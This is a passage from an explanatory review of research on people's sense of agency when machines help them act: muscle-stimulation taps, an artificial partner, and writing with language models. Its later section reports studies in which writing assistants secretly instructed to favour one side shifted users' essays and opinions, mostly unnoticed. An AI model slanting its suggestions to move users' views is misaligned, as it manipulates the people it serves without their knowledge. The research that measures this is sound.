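So the machine could act about 80 milliseconds early, but that was the halfway point of a gradual decline in people's feeling that the tap was their own. For head starts of up to 80 milliseconds, ratings averaged 5.13 with a standard deviation of 2.16, so people accepted many of these taps as their own and rejected others. The halfway point also varied between people, and Kasahara and colleagues describe two participants for whom it came at 118 and 128 milliseconds.

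To make people tap 80 milliseconds sooner, the researchers started from a typical reaction time of 280 milliseconds, allowed 40 for the pulse to take effect, and sent the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target (280 − 80 − 40). Twelve new people tried this timing. Their ratings of how much they felt they had tapped were higher than when the pulse came with the target, but lower than when they tapped unaided and felt only a tingle (6.4 on average). When they had no intention to tap and let the same pulse move their relaxed finger, the average was 1.1, meaning they had almost no feeling of having tapped.

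The gain in this second group was probably nearer 50 milliseconds than 80. A pulse delivered at the same time as the target produced a tap after about 19 milliseconds, so a pulse 160 milliseconds after the target should have produced one at about 179. These people had averaged 229 in practice. A timing that suits the average person can be too early or too late for a particular person.

Kasahara and colleagues explain the effect by the time people take to become aware of an intention, about 200 milliseconds, during which a fitting movement can pass for the intended one. The conditions in Wegner's theory also roughly held, since participants had already thought of tapping, the finger did what they had in mind, and the vibration hid the stimulation as a rival cause. One participant who gave some taps the top rating believed those trials had no stimulation.

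That belief was false, but "I did it" is not plainly false, because the participant had already decided to tap and would have done so a moment later without the machine. The machine determined when the tap happened.

### When the person decides not to move

A pulse at a fixed time works only if the person was already going to move. *Whose touch is this?* (Tajima, Nishida and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases in which the person and the machine succeed or fail together from cases in which the machine forces a success or a failure on the person. Tanaka and colleagues tested how a forced failure affects people's sense of control. Twelve people had to press a sensor when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. One device delivered its pulse at a time matched to each person's speed, whichever light was on. The other measured electrical activity in the finger muscle, which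 begins before the finger moves, and delivered a pulse only once the muscle had become active.

| Average rating of control (1–7) | Green light, press | Red light, keep still |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse at a fixed time | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Pulse triggered by the person's own muscle | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The low rating for the fixed pulse on red lights is accurate, since it made people press when they were trying not to. Eight of the 12 participants said that the system had taken over. The green lights are more informative, because there both devices helped people do what they meant to do. The fixed pulse produced a press only about 10 milliseconds sooner than the muscle-triggered one (232 against 242). On Kasahara's curve, that difference should lower the rating by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the ratings differed by 1.8. Participants had probably learned that the fixed pulse would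 come whatever they decided, and so gave themselves less credit even when they had meant to press.

The muscle-triggered device still made people about 23 milliseconds faster in a simpler task with no red lights. Its contribution was noticeable, and seven participants described a feeling of collaborating with it. One gave the device 40% of the credit and their own brain 60%.

### An artificial partner that might step in

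A partner that could act can change how much control people feel, even when it does nothing. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (2026), Le, Burke and Bayliss had people press a key to stop a growing circle before it turned red. The later they pressed, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others with "Bobby", which the researchers introduced as an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that stepped in on 30% of trials, and only when the circle was almost at full size.

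A tone sounded when the circle stopped. After each trial, participants held down a key to reproduce the delay between the tone and a change in the circle's colour, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The analysis covered only trials on which participants had stopped the circle themselves. A second experiment added blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. In the table, a shorter reproduced delay means more binding.

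| | Control, first experiment (123 people) | Control, second experiment (102 people) | Reproduced delay ÷ true delay, first | Reproduced delay ÷ true delay, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | not tested | 69.7 | not tested | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People felt less control when Bobby could step in, but his merely watching made no reliable difference. They felt less control even on trials where they alone had stopped the circle, which makes sense in terms of contingency. When a participant worked alone, the circle always stopped in time if she pressed and never if she didn't, so her control was 1 − 0 = 1. With Bobby, it would have stopped on about 30% of trials without her, so her control was roughly 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Her rating also fell, by 5 to 10 points out of 100.

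The contingency may not be the whole explanation. Le and colleagues describe earlier work by Francesca Ciardo and others in which people had to stop a balloon inflating before it burst. They felt less control when a robot or a person might also stop it, but not when a mechanical pump might. People may count something as a rival only if it seems to act for itself. However, participants who were more inclined to see human qualities in machines did not respond differently to Bobby.

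The binding results showed the opposite pattern. People judged the delay to be shorter when Bobby could act, and Le and colleagues conclude that their implicit sense of agency rose. They suggest that an action feels more like one's own when one could have left it to somebody else. The evidence for the rise is thin. In the first experiment, the data were only 2.3 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none, and 3 times more likely when both experiments were combined. In the second, binding when Bobby only watched did not differ reliably from binding when people worked alone or when Bobby could act, so the experiment does not establish that his ability to act caused the increase. The researchers acknowledge that binding may reflect causation more than agency. If it does, the results need not mean that participants felt both more and less in control at once.

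### A button that presses itself

In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency* (2026), Roselli, Navare and colleagues asked how little an artificial agent has to do before people show signs of vicarious agency towards it. Earlier studies had found binding when people watched a humanoid robot act or a small wheeled robot move, but not when the wheeled robot sent a digital command or a computer acted without a body. In one of the team's two experiments, participants pressed a button and judged when the resulting tone sounded. In the other, new participants watched a button go down under a computer's control, with no finger or robot arm pressing it.

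Binding appeared in both experiments. Brain recordings suggested that people's own presses and the self-pressing button involved partly different processes. When people pressed the button themselves, an early response to the tone seemed to reflect predictions from the motor system. When the button pressed itself, the evidence pointed to a slightly later response, which the researchers link to more cognitive prediction. They conclude that vicarious agency towards a machine needs only a visible sign that an action has happened, not the action itself.

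This depends on treating binding as a sense of agency, an assumption that is hard to defend when a button presses itself. That setup closely resembles the no-hand condition in Suzuki's virtual reality experiment, and Buehner's mechanical causes also produced binding. A simpler reading is that participants saw the button go down, took it to be the cause of the tone, and judged the two to be close together in time, without feeling that they controlled the button.

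### What decides whether help adds to felt control

If binding is set aside, the ratings are less contradictory than they first appear.

| Set-up | What the machine did | Could people tell? | Did it serve their aim? | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging dot | Withheld wrong turns | Almost never | Yes | Rose |
| Flight simulator | Took over choosing, setting and engaging | Yes | Yes | Fell at every step |
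| Muscle-triggered pulse | Completed a movement the person had begun | Yes | Yes | Stayed fairly high |
| Fixed pulse, red light | Moved a finger the person meant to keep still | Yes | No | Almost disappeared |
| Bobby | Might act in the person's place | Yes | Yes | Fell slightly |

The autopilot and Bobby both served the person's aim, yet ratings of control fell, so serving that aim is not enough to raise felt control. Hiding the help makes a large difference. In the dot task, the computer only withheld turns and never added one, so participants never saw the dot make a turn they had not ordered. They saw no other cause to credit, so exclusivity held. When machines took a visible part, people gave them some of the credit.

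Visible help does not always reduce felt control much, though. People using the muscle-triggered pulse knew about it and still gave high ratings, apparently because it came only after they had decided to move. The autopilot's first step, by contrast, was to take over the decision. Felt control therefore seems to stay high when a machine carries out what a person has decided, and to fall when the machine decides or might act regardless of the person's decision. The wording of the question also matters. Students rated whether the dot was under their control, which focuses on where it went, while participants at the flight simulator rated whether they had caused the manoeuvre, which focuses on who did the work.

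These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, including the task, the scale and the length of each trial. A direct test would repeat the dot task and tell half of the participants that the computer was discarding their wrong presses. If people infer control from success alone, the help should raise both groups' ratings equally. If seeing another possible cause also matters, the help should raise the informed group's ratings less, or lower them. Wen and colleagues predict that automation will probably strengthen the sense of agency if it improves performance without the operator's awareness. An operator in that position could not tell from her sense of control how well she would perform without the help.

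## Writing with a language model

Students steering a lagging dot felt more in control when a computer discarded many of their key presses, because the dot went where they wanted. A writing assistant can also give people a text they are happy with. Whether they would be wrong to feel in control of it depends on what counts as real control over a text.

### What it means to control a text

A person controls a text to the extent that it would have said something else if she had wanted something else. This is the contingency measure again, with her wishes in place of a button press:

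control = P(the text argues X | she wants X) − P(the text argues X | she does not want X)

Suppose a woman uses a language model, a program that writes by predicting likely next words, to help her write to the council about closing a street to cars. Suppose she could write the letter many times, sometimes when she favours the plan and sometimes when she opposes it. In this invented example, 95% of her letters support the plan when she favours it, and 15% still do when she opposes it, because the program tends to support the plan and she leaves in some of its sentences. Her control over the letter's position is the difference, 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. If the program supported the plan whatever she wanted and she sent the letter unread, her control would be zero, even if she agreed with every word.

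Someone who writes a letter with a language model may have more control over the position the letter takes than over its wording. Being able to change a sentence gives her control only if she reads it and would bother to change it.

The formula also takes her wishes as given. If the suggestions persuade her to support the plan while she is writing, the letter will match her wishes and she will appear to have full control. To find out whether people would have wanted the same thing without the suggestions, experimenters have to compare them with people who wrote alone. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, a theoretical paper, separates agency over decisions from agency over actions and outcomes, partly because generative AI can influence a choice before the person acts on it.

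### What each theory predicts

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built a typical sentence-completion assistant for their study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. When a writer paused, the assistant used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to generate a continuation, which began to appear in grey about a second and a half later. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, request another or keep typing.

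Suppose a woman types "Social media helps people" and stops to think, and a language model adds "stay in touch with distant relatives." According to Wegner's theory, she will feel that she wrote the phrase if she had a matching thought before it appeared and sees no other cause.

The phrase will probably match her thought, because the model continues from what she has already typed. When Jakesch and colleagues first tried to make their assistant argue for one side, its suggestions still followed writers who argued strongly for the other side. They had to insert a second hidden instruction to stop this.

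It is harder to say whether her thought came first. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI suggestions shift from retrieving ideas from memory to judging and elaborating the ideas on the screen. The thought often comes with the suggestion, but it still comes before the key press that accepts it, much as the word "swan" came before the stop in I Spy. So the theory predicts that she will feel she chose to include the phrase, but not whether she will feel she thought of it. She may not know whether she did, because a half-formed thought has no exact words to compare with those on the screen.

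The third condition, exclusivity, depends on how visible the AI is. A suggestion in grey text is an obvious rival cause. Once the writer accepts it, it looks like everything else she has typed, so the phrase should feel more like her own later than when it first appeared.

When a writer presses a key to accept a word suggested in grey, the comparator model explains only her feeling that she accepted it. She expects the word to join her sentence, and it does.

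According to cue integration theory, the fact that a writer can see the AI should outweigh other signs of authorship while she is writing. Later she will have to rely on the remaining signs, such as the style of a sentence or a memory of working on it, and she will misjudge who wrote the sentence when those signs are misleading.

The theories make a simpler prediction when a program works alone for an hour and returns a finished report. The person should feel that she asked for the report but not that she wrote it, because her thought came long before the sentences and matched only their general purpose, and the program plainly caused them.

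### Postcards from New York

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, tested how people feel about texts that a model wrote for them. In July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of a GPT-3 card, chose one of three GPT-3 cards, and received one that they could not change. The researchers had generated all the GPT-3 texts beforehand, and the "generate" button only started a three-second wait.

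Participants then marked a line from "me" to "AI" to show who the text should belong to, who had controlled its content and who had taken the lead. They placed all three kinds of AI-written card much closer to the AI than the card they had written, and the three did not differ reliably in ownership. However, people felt most in control when they wrote the card, less when they edited an AI-written one, and least when they chose or received one.

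They also rated some statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are the median answers:

| Statement | Wrote it | Edited it | Chose it | Received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was a tool I could control | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The AI was a ghostwriter | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| I was writing and the AI was assisting | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| The AI was writing and I was assisting | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |

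People judged fairly accurately how much they contributed to the cards. If anything, they underestimated it, because choosing one of three cards gives some control and they rated it no higher than having no choice. But with only 30 people, a small difference could have gone undetected.

Other studies also find that help from a model makes people feel less like authors. Draxler and colleagues cite an experiment by Lehmann and others in which people felt more like authors when they wrote their own texts than when they received suggestions. In a brainstorming study by Guo and others, working with a chatbot reduced people's feeling of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people received suggestions only when they asked for them. They still felt some ownership, but less than when they wrote unaided. The researchers think that deciding when to ask preserves some sense of agency. That is plausible,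 but the study did not include unrequested suggestions for comparison.

People may even feel less control than they have. *Rethinking personhood and agency* suggests that as systems behave more like agents, people may come to see the systems as responsible for the outcome, even if people's own control over it is unchanged.

In their second study, in December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people two finished postcards each, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both, and participants could not edit either. They felt slightly more ownership of the card they thought an AI had written, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation that only just reached significance. Their sense of control did not differ between the cards. People may more readily see a named person as the author than they would a program, which several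 participants described as a tool.

### Whose name goes on the card

In the first study, participants posted their cards on a website and filled in the author's name. They mostly thought the AI-written cards belonged to the AI, but for each method only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

These participants signed the card knowing that the AI had written it, so they were not under an illusion of authorship. The facilitators who credited their own words to a disabled client were sincerely mistaken. Seventeen of the 30 participants thought nobody should have to disclose such help. One called the AI just a tool for getting the writer's own meaning across. Others thought friends would be offended to learn that the sender had not written the message.

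The design of the form also mattered. The first study left the author field blank for people to fill in, and at most 23% credited the AI. The second offered a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of the 96 participants (74%) credited the AI, although the study also differed in other ways. How often people credit an AI is therefore a poor guide to what they feel. Across participants in the second study, feeling that the card belonged to the AI correlated only weakly with naming it as an author (0.24).

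Participants credited the supposed human ghostwriter somewhat more often, in 79 cases out of 96. Draxler and colleagues report this gap as highly significant, with a test value of 31.92. But the test they name compares how many people credited only one ghostwriter with how many credited only the other, and with a net difference of eight people its value cannot exceed 8. Either one of the figures is wrong or the test used other counts, so the gap may be less certain than reported.

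### What people remember a week later

Participants in the postcard study judged authorship soon after producing the text, but in *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) waited a week before asking. Their 184 participants first came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and worked alone on the rest.

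A week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that were new to them. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether AI had helped them come up with the idea and whether it had helped them write the sentence. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, as estimated by a statistical model.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
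|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had written a sentence about the AI's idea, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, a higher error rate than guessing would have produced. They were nearly as confident about these ideas as about the ones they had thought of themselves, and no more confident when right than when wrong.

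This resembles the finding that people who improve someone else's idea often claim it later. In the memory test, participants saw only the sentence, not the original keywords, and 58% said that style could help them tell who had written something. A sentence in a person's own style is good evidence that they wrote it, but not that they had the idea behind it. Source monitoring and cue integration theories both predict such errors. The AI's role was obvious while people were working, since they had to paste its ideas from a chat window, but that did not prevent errors a week later.

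Some of the 62% may not be errors about who had the idea. Participants using the chatbot could paste its text or delete parts of it but could not type an answer, so someone who already had an idea could enter it only by getting the chatbot to produce it. She would have been right to think the idea was hers, but the researchers would have counted it as the AI's.

People also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with about 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. If the four combinations of who had the idea and who wrote the sentence were equally common, people claimed roughly 41% of the AI's ideas and credited it with about 22% of their own.

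Zindulka and colleagues also estimated that when people had no memory of the source, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. So they leaned towards claiming ideas and disowning sentences. The researchers had suggested that fluent AI text might create especially convincing illusions of authorship, because people mistake text that is easy to process for their own. The guesses about sentences suggest the opposite, perhaps because people now expect polished writing from an AI and take fluency as a sign that they did not write it.

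People were also less likely to remember a sentence at all when the AI had supplied both the idea and the wording (87.9%) than when they had supplied both themselves (97.6%). Zindulka and colleagues cite a small study in which people who wrote essays with a language model recalled less of them, and showed weaker engagement in brain recordings, than people who worked alone or used a search engine. Someone who remembers little of a text has less evidence about who wrote it, but forgetting a text is not the same as mistakenly believing you wrote it.

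### Suggestions with a slant

To study writers' opinions, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had the GPT-3 assistant, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Judges rated a sample of the assistant's complete sentences and found that 86% took the intended side.

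A separate group of 500 judges rated what participants had written. Compared with people who wrote alone, people whose assistant favoured social media were more likely to argue that it was good (a ratio of 2.04), and people with the critical assistant were more likely to argue that it was bad (a ratio of 2). These are probably odds ratios, because they come from a logistic regression. If so, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%.

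Participants wrote most of their sentences (63%) without accepting any suggested words, and accepted only 11.5% whole. One in four participants accepted no suggestions. People who wrote quickly were more affected, but the posts of those who took four to six minutes also moved towards the assistant's side.

Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far in the other direction. Both shifts were small, around a fifth of a standard deviation, and were measured only minutes after the writing.

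Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10% of those who shared its view, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". But the question asked about balance and reasonableness together, and a person could fairly call one-sided suggestions reasonable. Of the people who shared the assistant's view, 34% said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not share its view.

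The experiment cannot show that any particular person who denied being influenced was wrong. The assistant could have produced the rise from 35% to 45% by changing the survey answers of only about ten people in a hundred, so most of those who denied any influence on their opinions may have been right. The effect on the posts was larger, so more people were probably wrong about the influence on their argument than about the influence on their views. People cannot check their own cases, because they cannot see the posts they would have written alone.

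Demand characteristics are an unlikely explanation, since only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. The study is less reliable in how it classified people by whether they already shared the assistant's view. The researchers asked about earlier opinions only after the task, to avoid committing people to a position, but by then the assistant had slightly changed how people remembered those opinions.

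It is less clear how the suggestions changed people's minds. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments alone changed them, because persuasion by argument should build up over time and the posts differed from the first sentence. But this is weak evidence, because one suggestion can change one sentence immediately. The researchers also propose that people infer what they think from what they have just written, much as people came to prefer a swapped photograph after explaining why they had supposedly chosen it.

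Opinions on other topics can move in the same way. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman (who also worked on the earlier study) and others published two experiments with 2,582 people in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants' attitudes in a survey after the task again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract, which beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

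Participants in these experiments kept a good deal of control over their posts, by the definition of control given at the start. They could ignore the assistant, and people who disagreed with it accepted fewer of its suggestions. But the assistant influenced what they decided to argue. A participant could truthfully say she was in control, because she chose every word, and still hold a view she would not have held without the suggestions.

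### Judging one's own ability

People who credit an AI's work to themselves might also overrate their own ability, as people who had used Google overestimated how well they would do without it. Zindulka and colleagues tested a narrower kind of overconfidence by asking participants, at the end of the memory test, how many answers they had got right. Participants overestimated by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, so someone who was right about the source of 40 ideas would have claimed about 45. Those who estimated higher scores for ideas did not reliably score higher.

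So people are unlikely to know when they need to check their records of who contributed what. This matters for writers who have to declare their use of AI to a court or a journal months later. These findings do not show that people overestimate how well they write. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people to write with a model, predict how well they would write without it, and then write alone. The postcard study suggests that people might not overestimate themselves much right after using the model, since they credited the AI with the text. They might overestimate themselves a week later if they had written up the ideas themselves.

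### Timing a key press

None of these writing experiments used an implicit measure of agency. Intentional binding is the obvious candidate, and pressing the tab key has an immediate effect. A researcher could delay the accepted word by a few hundred milliseconds and ask people to estimate the time between the keypress and the word.

Intentional binding is already hard to interpret with simple key presses, and working with a machine may make it harder. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that when people moved together with a partner, binding was related to the sense of agency if the partner was a person but not if it was a computer. If the same holds for writing with a language model, a change in binding would not show whether the writer felt in control.

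Binding would also measure the wrong event. A short interval estimate might suggest that the writer felt, correctly, that she had put the word on the page. It would not show whether she felt the idea was hers or whether she would have had it without the assistant.
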